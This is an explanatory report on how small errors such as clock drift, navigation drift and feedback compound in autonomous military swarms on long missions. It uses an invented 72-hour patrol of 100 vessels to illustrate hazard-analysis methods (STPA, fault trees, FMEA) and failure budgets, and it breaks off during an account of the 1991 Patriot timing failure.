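# How small errors compound in autonomous military swarms on long missions, and how to model and bound them

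## Swarms, feedback and the ways a small deviation can grow

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate through shared software and messages. A few people set a task for the whole group, and the software divides the work among the vehicles. Armed forces want swarms because a small crew can run many cheap aircraft, boats or ground vehicles, and because the group may carry on after losing some members or its link to base. But the messages that coordinate the vehicles can also spread errors. If one vehicle has its own position slightly wrong, its neighbours may steer by that wrong position. On a mission of several days with few people watching, nobody may notice the error until vehicles collide.

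A small error begins as a deviation, a difference between what a vehicle does or estimates and what the plan assumes, before anything has failed. A deviation compounds when later steps build on it. In an invented mission, 100 unarmed vessels patrol a stretch of sea for 72 hours. A vessel whose clock gains one second a day is three seconds fast by the end. At 10 knots it covers about 5 metres a second, so neighbours that rely on its time stamps place it some 15 metres from its true position. That hardly matters while the vessels keep a kilometre apart, but it could sink one in a narrow channel.

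### What makes a group a swarm

Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), called "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine because people routinely apply it to large Russian raids with Shahed long-range attack drones. A hundred drones flying pre-set routes to one city share little beyond a timetable, so if one strays, the rest fly on unchanged. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes a spectrum from formations with a remote pilot for each robot to self-organised collectives that move as a single entity, and reserves "swarm" for the self-organised end. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, uses the term more loosely for robots that people command as collaborative groups. This looser definition is more useful for judging safety, because shared software and messages are enough to carry one vehicle's error to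 another.

Swarms often coordinate through local rules, which tell each vehicle how to respond to its near neighbours but don't specify the shape of the whole group. For example, each patrol vessel might keep at least 500 metres from the nearest other vessel, steer towards the widest gap nearby and broadcast its position every ten seconds. The vessels then spread out evenly over the area, although no rule requires it, and close up again when one drops out. Ants find the shortest way to food similarly, by following and reinforcing one another's scent trails.

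This is called emergent behaviour. It arises from the interaction of the parts and is hard to predict from the parts alone. It can also be useless or harmful. For example, two vessels that detect the same gap may both steer for it, come too close, turn away, detect the gap again and repeat the manoeuvre until they run short of fuel, even though each vessel's software follows all its rules.

A swarm also needs a way to assign tasks. Under central command, one computer ashore or aboard a lead vehicle keeps the map of the whole situation and assigns every task, so an error in that map misdirects every vehicle. Under distributed command, the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves. For example, each might broadcast its distance from an unknown ship and leave the job to the nearest. Losing any one computer then doesn't stop the group, but if two vessels miss each other's messages, both may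 take the job, or neither may. Real systems mix the two. According to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a reconnaissance drone in Ukrainian missions maps the route while the bomber drones work out the order of attack. Swarmer, the company that makes the software, says that people approve the strikes.

Designers both seek and fear emergent behaviour. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo suggested that individual drones in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable, for instance because a defender cannot guess where each one will go. He gave no measurements. Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, has claimed something close to a demonstration. According to Mediafax's *Noul război*, the company said that some defensive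 drones lost their connection for a time during a September exercise and the formation kept working. Hälterlein argues that a machine swarm modelled on a natural one inherits its dangers along with its adaptability. He found that military planners were moving towards looser, less direct command as a result, hoping to keep the useful behaviour without letting it run out of control. An assessor therefore cannot simply forbid all behaviour that the rules do not state, because much of it is what the buyer is paying for.

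### What armed forces have tested

Most tests that armed forces made public in 2025 and 2026 involved few vehicles, and the accounts seldom give the length of a single run. Dstl reported in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of trials with a swarm of eight aircraft. Two groups of companies supplied competing versions. The first phase ended in April 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reported by Forces News, and the Army has run field trials since May.

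The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment focused on data, in which British, American and Australian swarms passed information to one another through national servers. The experiment lasted three weeks, and the real missions came only in the third. Mediafax reported that the three countries' June trial on Salisbury Plain used up to six drones at once.

A larger US Army test took place on 12 November 2026, when a ground robot at Grafenwoehr, Germany, launched 18 drones in what TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze* described as an autonomous attack. GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера* notes that the Army has not explained whether the drones exchanged data or only flew preloaded tasks. Without that information, we can learn little from the test about how errors pass between vehicles. Other demonstrations were smaller or reported in less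 detail. Defense and Munitions published a company's account of one operator commanding three strike drones in Florida. The German armed forces announced a successful trial in December 2025, but Vesti.bg's *Германия обяви успешно изпитание на рояк от дронове, базиран на AI* does not give the number of drones.

A Royal Navy (2025) trial comes closest to the invented patrol in length. It ran five uncrewed boats during 72 hours of training off Scotland. Each boat had a team of two aboard a ship in Portsmouth, 500 miles away, with one person piloting and the other watching the onboard systems and data. The boats did not coordinate themselves. At that ratio, a patrol of 100 vessels would need 200 people on every watch. The Navy says the boats can also operate as a swarm and will eventually operate without direct human control.

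Drone swarms have been used in combat, but on a small scale. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), relaying the Wall Street Journal, cited a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used Swarmer's system more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight, and tests had reached 25. Well into 2026, the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre said in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality* that drone swarms were still in the testing phase. Robert Tollast, in a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, thinks most current technology amounts to one operator with many platforms, and that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

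The large drone numbers come from claims and plans. In January 2026, Chinese state television said that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026, in *PLA Watch*). The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group claims that one person can control 96, and in a video quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), its engineers say the drones can finish a mission with no signal. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* cites a Russian defence ministry magazine's claim of combat groups of 20 to 30. None of these accounts includes independent confirmation. Swarmer was preparing a test with 100 drones in 2025, and its founder said in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that he wanted hundreds.

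A group of 100 is not new. Tollast recalls that an American F-18 released 100 small Perdix drones in a 2016 demonstration, and Janes reported a British trial of 20 drones under three operators in 2021. Neither account describes a self-coordinating group of 100 vehicles operating for 72 hours. Results from eight vehicles cannot be scaled up to 100 by multiplication either. A group of *n* vehicles contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight aircraft and 4,950 for 100 vessels. Vessels that communicate only with near neighbours use far fewer of those links, but the number of possible interactions still grows much faster than the number of vessels.

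### How a small deviation grows

Whether a deviation matters depends on how the system responds to it. A linear response is proportional to its cause. For example, a heading error of one degree puts a vessel about 17 metres off its track after a kilometre, and an error of two degrees puts it about 35 metres off. In a nonlinear response, the effect is not proportional to the cause, as when doubling a ground vehicle's speed roughly quadruples its braking distance.

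Feedback occurs when the result of an action influences the next action. Negative feedback opposes a deviation, as when an autopilot turns the rudder back towards the planned course. Positive feedback adds to the deviation, as when a vessel loses messages on a crowded radio channel and resends them, which crowds the channel further and causes more losses. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor *g*, so an initial deviation *x*₀ becomes *gⁿx*₀ after *n* steps. Over 50 steps, a deviation of one metre shrinks to about 5 millimetres if *g* = 0.9 and grows to 117 metres if *g* = 1.1. Delay can make a helpful correction harmful, because a rudder command based on an old position may push the vessel across its course and out on the other side.

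A threshold is a level at which a system's response changes abruptly. A radio channel with room for 100 messages a second may work well at 90 and lose a large share of them at 110. Straight Arrow News reported that early Ukrainian swarm missions overloaded their networks. A trial that stays below a threshold does not reveal it, which is another reason to be cautious about results from six or eight aircraft.

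Coupling is how much, and how quickly, one vehicle's state changes another's. If a vessel stops dead, a follower 50 metres behind at 10 knots has about ten seconds to react, while one 5 kilometres behind has about a quarter of an hour. Even vessels far out of sight of each other are tightly coupled if they plan from the same map and one bad report can change that map for all of them within seconds.

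A small deviation can grow into a large loss by four routes. The first is accumulation, in which the deviation grows inside one vehicle. A vessel that has lost satellite navigation estimates each new position from the last, so earlier errors carry over into later estimates. After enough hours, the accumulated error can run the vessel aground without any other vessel contributing to it.

Amplification requires several vehicles, but none of them has to be faulty. For example, the leader of a column of vessels slows a little. The vessel behind reacts late and slows more, and the next slows more again, until a vessel far down the line has to stop or swerve. If each follower slowed less than the one ahead, the disturbance would die away.

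A chain failure, or cascade, starts when something breaks, and each failure then helps cause the next. If one vessel's engine fails, its neighbours stretch their patrols to cover the gap, which burns more fuel and strains their own engines. When another engine fails, the remaining vessels have a larger gap to cover. In amplification, by contrast, a disturbance grows as it passes between vehicles that all still work.

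Many vehicles can also fail together without influencing one another, because the same condition or defect affects them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A software update with a faulty date calculation could stop all 100 vessels in the same minute. Weather can also be a common cause, as when wind brought down hundreds of light-show drones at Docklands in Melbourne in 2023.

The routes need different remedies, so it is important not to mistake one for another. Wider spacing gives followers time to damp an amplified disturbance but does not fix a faulty update. Spare vessels can replace a few that have drifted off, but a faulty update will stop the spares too if they run the same software. One route can also lead to another. The vessel with the fast clock accumulates its error alone for two days, hits a neighbour on the third, and leaves a gap that starts a chain failure. An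 investigator who looked only at the final hours would find overworked engines and miss the clock error.

### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems are bound to produce such combinations because they are both complex and tightly coupled. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where several small failures interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that processes run at their own pace, in a fixed order and with little slack, so people have no time to work out what is happening. In a system with both properties, failures will eventually combine in an unforeseen way, too fast for operators to respond. Perrow called such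 accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, however often they happen. Where the system could also do catastrophic harm, he favoured radical redesign or giving the technology up.

Safety devices can also add risk. A backup is one more part that interacts with the rest of the system, and people who trust it may pay less attention or run the system faster.

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied why American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had very few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. They and later researchers, who call these "high-reliability organisations", attributed this record to work habits. Staff report small anomalies and treat them as symptoms of something wrong in the system. They don't settle for the first simple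 explanation, and in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. These researchers accept that complexity and tight coupling can produce accidents of Perrow's kind, but deny that such accidents are inevitable.

Perrow's theory predicts that the patrol's worst loss will come from a combination of faults that is on nobody's list, and that an extra layer of monitoring software may contribute to it. High-reliability research predicts that the patrol can run safely if its people find and correct deviations early. But the habits it describes are human habits, and a swarm is built partly to reduce the number of people needed. A carrier's deck is full of people who can notice a problem and speak up. A crew of three, the size Swarmer advertises for its system, cannot watch 100 vessels that way, and cannot watch them at all during a radio blackout. People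 can do some of the work before and after a mission by checking the logs for near misses. Software would have to do the rest, and the carrier studies provide no evidence that it can.

Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically on the order of tens of thousands of times and did not. No military swarm has a public record that would meet this standard. Swarmer's founder told Defense One that Ukrainian forces had carried out more than 70,000 operations with his software, but he did not break that figure down by group size or say how many operations failed.

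Perrow's theory cannot supply the missing number, because it has no units for complexity or coupling, and "inevitable" is compatible with almost any failure rate. If each mission carries the same independent chance *p* of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *N* missions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. However small *p* is, this approaches certainty as *N* grows. With *p* at one in ten, an accident is more likely than not by the seventh mission. With *p* at one in a million, it takes about 693,000 missions to reach the same odds. Both systems would have normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but only the second is fit to send to sea. The theory is also hard to refute, because its defenders can respond to any long safe record by saying that the accident has not happened yet. The rival school is hard to refute too, because its defenders can say after any disaster that the organisation had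 stopped being highly reliable.

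## Defining the mission, the losses to prevent and the routes to them

An assessor deciding whether a swarm may sail first records how long the mission will last, where it will go and what conditions it will face. For the invented patrol, the assessor might write that 100 unarmed vessels sail in a line for 72 hours, 500 metres apart, at about 10 knots. The line is 49.5 kilometres long and crosses coastal water that ferries and fishing boats also use. Waves stay below two metres. An opponent may jam radio and satellite navigation for hours at a time, and three people ashore watch the whole group.

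The assessor then compares each item with the operating envelope, which is the conditions, areas and durations in which tests have shown that the swarm works. If the tests stopped at one-metre waves, the patrol lies outside the envelope, and somebody has to test further or change the plan. A mismatch is harder to catch when nobody has thought of the item as a condition. Paul Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), describes how eight F-22 fighters on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. The flight would have fallen within an envelope that listed only speed, height and weather.

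Next come the losses. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, and they advise against naming parts or causes at this stage. The patrol's list could be short:

- someone aboard another ship dies or is injured
- the swarm loses 20 or more of its vessels in one mission, which counts as swarm failure
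- part of the line goes unwatched for more than an hour

"Engine failure" does not belong there because it is only one of many causes of a lost vessel, and an analyst who starts from it may miss the others.

The assessor also lists every order and message that could contribute to a loss. The crew ashore can start, move, recall or halt the patrol. Software aboard each vessel sets its speed and heading, and orders it to close up when the vessel ahead drops out. The vessels send one another time-stamped position reports, notices that a vessel has dropped out, and updates to a shared map. For each entry, the assessor records the harm it could do if it were wrong, late or missing. A false position report might cause two vessels to collide, while a false map update could send all 100 towards the same rock. Even a correct halt order needs an entry, because 100 vessels stopping in a ferry lane would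 endanger the ferry.

### Setting a failure budget

A failure budget is the largest chance of each loss that the people responsible will accept. To find out what a budget demands of the vessels, the assessor needs a failure rate. Suppose that each vessel fails on average once in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous running, and that every failure costs the vessel. The patrol amounts to 100 × 72 = 7,200 vessel-hours, so the expected number of failures is 0.72. If failures are independent and the rate λ stays constant, the chance of at least one among *N* vessels in *T* hours is

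*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*NT*)

which here gives 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%. A vessel that seems dependable on its own belongs to a group that is slightly more likely than not to lose a member in three days.

Holding that chance to 1% requires a rate of −ln(0.99)/7,200, or about 1.4 failures per million vessel-hours. That is about 1/72 of the assumed rate, or one failure in about 82 vessel-years of running. Cheap boats are unlikely to be that reliable, and they probably don't need to be if the patrol can continue without a few of them.

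More seriously, a budget for "at least one failure" treats the loss of one vessel and the loss of 100 as the same event. A fleet that loses nothing in 99 missions out of 100 and all 100 vessels in the other one meets the 1% budget. Most commanders would prefer the fleet with the assumed failure rate, which loses fewer vessels per mission on average (0.72 against 1) and hardly ever more than three in one mission, but that fleet misses the budget by a wide margin.

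Swarm failure therefore needs its own budget, say one mission in 1,000. With independent failures at the assumed rate, the chance of losing 20 or more vessels in one patrol is about 4 in 10²³. That figure is not credible, because a single storm or faulty update that caused such a loss in one mission in 10,000 would make the true chance more than 10¹⁸ times higher. Almost all of the swarm-failure budget therefore goes to shared causes and failures that spread, and more reliable engines would barely change the risk of swarm failure.

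Another weakness of the formula is that *N* and *T* appear only as a product, so 100 vessels at sea for 72 hours have the same calculated risk as 7,200 vessels at sea for one hour. Nine eight-hour trips by 100 vessels also total 7,200 vessel-hours. A navy could measure a failure rate on those trips that seems well suited to judging the 72-hour patrol. But the rate would not reflect faults that take two days to develop, because no vessel ran for more than eight hours at a time.

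### How much harm before someone steps in

A budget limits how often losses happen. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" to describe how bad a failure could become. It is the damage an autonomous system could do after it fails to perform properly and before a person can correct it. In a weapon, it depends on the inherent hazard (the task, the setting and the weapon's power), the time between failure and correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ordnance carried and the geographic reach.

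Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars. Two exist: the American HARM missile and the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a radar and dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones, only one of which needs a person to approve each target. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and targeting software, and that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

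| Weapon | Freedom to search | Wrong targets it could hit | When a person can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | about 4.5 minutes of flight, towards a chosen target | one | before each launch |
| Harpy | over 2.5 hours, across a wide area | one | before each launch; recall may be impossible |
| Drone that asks for approval | wide area, but cannot fire alone | one per approval | before each shot |
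| Drone that decides alone | 8 to 24 hours, perhaps thousands of miles | as many as its missiles allow | before take-off |

The Harpy can search for more than 30 times as long as the HARM flies, so it is far more likely to come across a wrong target, even with a warhead of the same size. But long endurance alone doesn't make a weapon worse. The drone that asks for approval could circle for hours and still have a damage potential close to the HARM's, because each mistake uses at most one missile and the operator can then refuse the next shot. This limit holds only if the operator knows enough to judge the target, and Scharre excludes approvals that are a formality.

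He adds that armed forces should add up the damage that all identical systems operating at one time could do, since a software flaw in one is probably present in all. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. In a swarm, this total matters more than the figure for any single vehicle. If a navy ran five patrols at once on the same software, the relevant number would be 500 vessels.

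The patrol carries no ordnance, so one of the five factors doesn't apply, but the other four do. A vessel that ignores its orders covers about 18.5 kilometres in an hour, so one that goes wrong at the start of six hours of jamming could be 111 kilometres away before the crew hears of it. Scharre notes that an autonomous weapon can cause serious trouble without firing, just by no longer responding to commands, and he compares it to a "mad guard dog". A runaway boat in a shipping lane would cause similar trouble, and 100 of them could close the lane. The five factors have different units, so they can't be combined into one score, but they are good enough to rank designs. They also help identify a simple improvement, which is to make each vessel stop by itself after an hour without contact. It could then travel only a sixth as far as one that carries on for six hours.

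### A collision in which nothing breaks

Knowing how much damage a failure could do does little to explain how it comes about. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in the handbook, is based on the idea that an accident can result from the way parts interact even though each of them works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a ferry service in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars would not start on arrival. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, and the devices worked as designed when the ferries carried the parked cars across the water.

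An STPA analyst first derives hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Designers or operators must be able to control it, so "a vessel comes within 200 metres of another vessel" is a hazard but fog is not. This hazard can lead to both injury and swarm failure. Inverting it gives the constraint that vessels must stay at least 200 metres apart.

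The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. On the patrol, the crew directs the swarm, each vessel's spacing software directs its autopilot, and the autopilot moves the engine and rudder. Position reports come back from the vessel ahead every ten seconds. For each order in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could create a hazard. Take the order to close up, which the spacing software gives when the vessel ahead has dropped out:

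- **The software does not give the order when it should.** A gap of a kilometre stays open. This threatens the watch on the line more than it threatens any vessel.
- **The software gives the order when it shouldn't.** The vessel ahead is still in its place, and the follower speeds up towards it.
- **The order comes at the wrong time.** A crippled vessel has begun to leave the line but has not yet cleared it.
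- **The order lasts too long or ends too soon.** The follower keeps its extra speed after filling the gap and runs up on the next vessel.

Each entry must state the true situation that makes the order dangerous. Later, when working backwards to explain the order, the analyst adds what the software has recorded about that situation. In the second case, suppose that the software treats a vessel as lost after 60 seconds without a valid report. Heavy traffic on the radio channel delays the reports from vessel B. Vessel A, next in line, removes B from its map and heads for the place 500 metres behind vessel C, which the map now shows as empty but where B still is. If A speeds up from 10 knots to 12, it reaches B in about eight minutes. The radio, the software and the engines have all met their specifications, but the rule that treats a vessel as lost when its reports stop is wrong.

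A camera that detects obstacles might prevent the collision, but Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep such an entry even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. The remedy is to add another constraint that forbids the software from ordering a vessel to close up until something besides silence, such as a radar sweep, confirms that the place ahead is empty. This is easy to add at the design stage, but adding it after delivery means changing the software on 100 vessels.

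### Fault trees and failure-mode tables

A fault tree, an older engineering tool for the same job, starts with one unwanted event and traces it back through AND and OR gates to basic failures. In *Fault Tree Analysis applied to an Autonomous Drone System*, David Mailland (2025) builds a teaching example whose top event is the loss of a drone during an autonomous mission. He then finds the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause that event.

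For the patrol, one such combination could be a wrong order to close up and a camera that misses the vessel ahead. If these errors are independent and have chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. A storm that disrupted the radio and obscured the camera's view would make the real chance much higher.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. It uses a failure-mode table with a row for each part, listing the ways the part can fail, the causes, the effects on the whole system and the countermeasures. A row for a satellite receiver might record that it can freeze on an old position, that a damaged aerial could cause this, and that the vessel would then report the wrong position.

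Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. Other evidence supports only part of this. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants scored 12% higher on effectiveness with STPA than with failure-mode tables (FMEA) and 21% higher than with fault trees, but they took an average of 22 minutes longer than with the tables and 28 minutes longer than with the trees. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) cites a comparison on a car's forward collision-avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures, so an assessor who dropped the tables could miss some of those failures.

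STPA's best official endorsement comes from a trial for the US Federal Aviation Administration. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that experts from aviation regulators and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard process, and found genuine flaws that independent teams using the existing methods had missed. The design was sensible because the experts did not know beforehand which problems had come up in service. The evidence is still somewhat weakened because Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors, and many of the findings are participants' opinions.

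The published comparison on a drone swarm is weaker evidence than its subject suggests, because it involved no experiment and no count of hazards. In *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, Kaloudi and Li (2021) drew on earlier literature to rate four methods on seven factors, using a hypothetical swarm in which an attacker feeds false data to the sensors. A version of STPA extended to security rated best for handling interactions, feedback and change over time, but it could not deal with uncertainty. Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities, and a framework built on event and fault trees handled uncertainty better but were too static to follow a changing system. A security version of the failure-mode table covered components one at a time. Kaloudi and Li concluded that the methods complement one another and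 that the field may need a new one. They also warned that the STPA version leaves out elements that might hide information from the analyst, such as control software based on neural networks.

Work with a real swarm has begun on a small scale. At the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied an STPA variant for coordination problems to a course in which trainees managed up to three drones. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or a suggestion, particularly while swapping roles. Alerts piled up until people missed some, and operators were unsure whether a drone would persist with its task. A table of component failures would miss these problems because none of them involves a broken part. Stensrud and colleagues consider fault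 trees and FMEA inadequate for such problems, though they did not run either method for comparison.

On this evidence, STPA is the better tool for finding what could go wrong on the patrol, especially in the software and in the interactions between people and vessels. But it has no step for estimating risk, so it cannot show whether the patrol meets its failure budget. The assessor needs fault trees or another probability model for that, and its estimates will cover only the events that someone thought to include.

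### A fault that appears at hour 60

All three methods can miss an assumption that nobody wrote down, and a common one is how long the mission will last. Suppose the patrol's spacing software discards any position report that seems more than five seconds old, a reasonable limit because old positions are dangerous. Jamming has cut off satellite time, so each vessel relies on its own clock. Vessel A's clock gains one second a day and vessel B's loses one, which is ordinary for a cheap quartz clock. B's fresh reports therefore look two seconds older to A each day, and from hour 60 onwards A discards all of them. A minute later, A treats B as sunk and moves into B's place.

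The failure-mode table may list a clock that stops or jumps to the wrong date, but it has no row for this case, because both clocks are within their specifications and neither has failed. The fault tree probably has a branch for lost reports, with a basic event such as "radio fails" at a constant hourly rate, so the branch gives the same risk at hour 2 as at hour 70. If the rate came from eight-hour trials, the tree applies it unchanged to all 72 hours.

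STPA comes closer. An analyst who asks why A might order itself to close up on a vessel that is still there could well think of discarded reports. The handbook lists a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time among the causes of bad orders. But that entry is only a prompt, and the analyst still needs the clocks' drift rate and the mission's length to work out that the problem appears at hour 60. If the designers had an eight-hour patrol in mind, the clocks would differ by less than a second by the end, and five seconds would look like a generous margin. A Patriot missile battery failed in 1991 because of this kind of timing error, which grew with every hour the system had been running.

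The handbook advises analysts to document their assumptions. For a long mission, the assessor can do this more specifically by listing each quantity that changes with running time, such as clock difference, position error, fuel, free memory and message log size, with the hour at which it crosses a limit in the software or machinery. The clock difference reaches its limit at 60 hours, so a 72-hour patrol is not permitted to start until the vessels can reset their clocks at sea without satellites.

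## Calculating how an error grows with time in one vehicle

How soon a deviation crosses its limit depends on how it grows, and a short trial can be a poor guide to that growth. The patrol lasts nine times as long as an eight-hour trial, but its errors might be three times as large or tens of thousands of times as large, depending on their cause.

| Cause of the error | Size after time *t* | Effect of running nine times as long |
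|---|---|---|
| Constant drift | *rt* | 9 times larger |
| Independent random errors | *s*√*t* | 3 times larger |
| Inertial navigation, constant accelerometer error | ½*bt*² | 81 times larger |
| Inertial navigation, constant gyroscope error | *gωt*³/6 | 729 times larger |
| Unstable feedback | *x*₀e^(*λt*) | 65,536 times larger between hours 8 and 72, if the error doubles every 4 hours |

Here *r* is the drift per hour, *s* is the typical random error after one hour, *b* and *ω* are the constant errors of the two motion sensors, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. *x*₀ is the initial error, and *λ* is its growth rate. The two inertial formulas hold only for the first several minutes.

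### Constant drift and random error

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The ship had left Bermuda at noon the day before and grounded at about 22:25, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*. The cable to its satellite receiver's antenna had come apart 52 minutes after departure, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* on the accident. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current.

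The ship sailed on for about 33.5 hours, so the average drift was only half a knot, or a quarter of a metre a second. At that rate, a patrol vessel without position fixes would drift 500 metres, the distance to its neighbour, in about half an hour. In six hours of jamming, it would drift 5.6 kilometres. If the current pushed all 100 vessels equally, they would keep their spacing, so none could detect the drift by comparing its position with its neighbours'.

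Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel. Suppose a vessel updates its estimated position once a minute, and each update adds an independent error of typically 5 metres, equally likely in either direction. After *n* updates, the typical total error (the standard deviation) is 5√*n* metres, or 39 metres after an hour and 329 metres after a whole patrol of 4,320 updates. If every error were 5 metres in the same direction, the total would be 21.6 kilometres.

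Many real errors lie between these extremes because they persist for a while. For example, wind may push a vessel to one side for an hour before it shifts. If each 5-metre error kept its direction for an hour, the vessel would drift 300 metres every hour, and the typical total after 72 hours would be 300√72 metres, or about 2.5 kilometres. The total still grows with the square root of time, but it is nearly eight times the figure for errors that change every minute. An assessor therefore needs to know how long errors persist as well as how large they are.

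Engineers measure this persistence in motion sensors by leaving the sensor still for hours and averaging its output over longer and longer windows, a technique called Allan variance. Fast noise averages away as the windows lengthen, while slow wandering remains. The US Air Force Academy course page *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* gives about six hours as the typical length of such a test. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) advises recording at least nine windows' worth of data, so a six-hour test covers windows of up to 40 minutes. That gives little evidence of whether the sensor wanders over a day. By the same rule, studying eight-hour windows requires a 72-hour recording.

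### Navigation without satellites

An inertial navigation system estimates movement without outside signals. Its accelerometers measure changes of speed and its gyroscopes measure turning. Software adds up these measurements to obtain speed, then adds up the speeds to obtain position, and errors accumulate at both stages. After time *t*, a constant accelerometer error *b* causes a speed error of *bt* and a position error of ½*bt*². With an error of 0.02 metres per second squared, the estimated position is off by 36 metres after one minute and 3.6 kilometres after ten. Random accelerometer noise causes a position error that grows more slowly, in proportion to *t*^1.5.

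Gyroscope errors usually matter more than accelerometer errors. An accelerometer cannot distinguish gravity from a change of speed, so the software has to subtract gravity, using the gyroscopes to track which way is down. If its estimate of "down" is wrong by 0.05 degrees, it leaves in a false sideways acceleration of 0.0086 metres per second squared. By the formula ½*bt*², this produces a position error of 3.9 metres after 30 seconds. The example is Woodman's, but he gives 7.7 metres, apparently because he left out the half.

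A constant gyroscope error *ω* makes the tilt grow as *ωt*. The false acceleration is then *gωt*, and integrating it twice gives a position error of *gωt*³/6. A gyroscope error of one degree per hour produces a position error of 1.7 metres after one minute and 1.7 kilometres after ten minutes.

Woodman measured the combined effect on a 30-gram motion sensor. He recorded 500 one-minute runs with the sensor lying still, and after a minute the software placed it 153 metres from its true position on average. Less than 2 metres of that was vertical, as expected if tilt were the cause. Substituting perfect accelerometer readings made almost no difference to the drift, while adding magnetometers, which sense direction like a compass, cut it to about 5 metres. Sensors have improved since 2007, but better ones only lower *b* and *ω*, so the error still grows with the same powers of time.

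These powers don't hold over 72 hours, because the software turns its estimate of "down" as its estimated position moves around the curved Earth. The resulting mismatch with gravity pushes the position error back, so the error swings with a period of 2π√(*R*/*g*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. This period, called the Schuler period, is about 84.4 minutes. In an ideal system, an accelerometer error of 0.02 metres per second squared would make the position error swing between zero and 26 kilometres, whereas extrapolating the powers would give an error of 672,000 kilometres after 72 hours.

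Gyroscope errors add a steady drift to the swing, so over many hours the error again grows roughly in proportion to time. USAFA advises running drift tests for at least 85 minutes, because a shorter test may record only the rising or falling part of a swing. An inertial system good enough for an airliner crossing an ocean may drift by a nautical mile an hour. At that rate, a vessel on the patrol would drift 500 metres, the distance between vessels, in 16 minutes.

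### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report on an investigation by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), attributes this failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the battery's computer ran.

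The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept its batteries in fixed positions. When a battery's radar detected a possible Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time it was last detected to calculate where it should appear next. The software then processed radar signals only from that area, called the range gate. If it found the object there, it confirmed that the object was a Scud.

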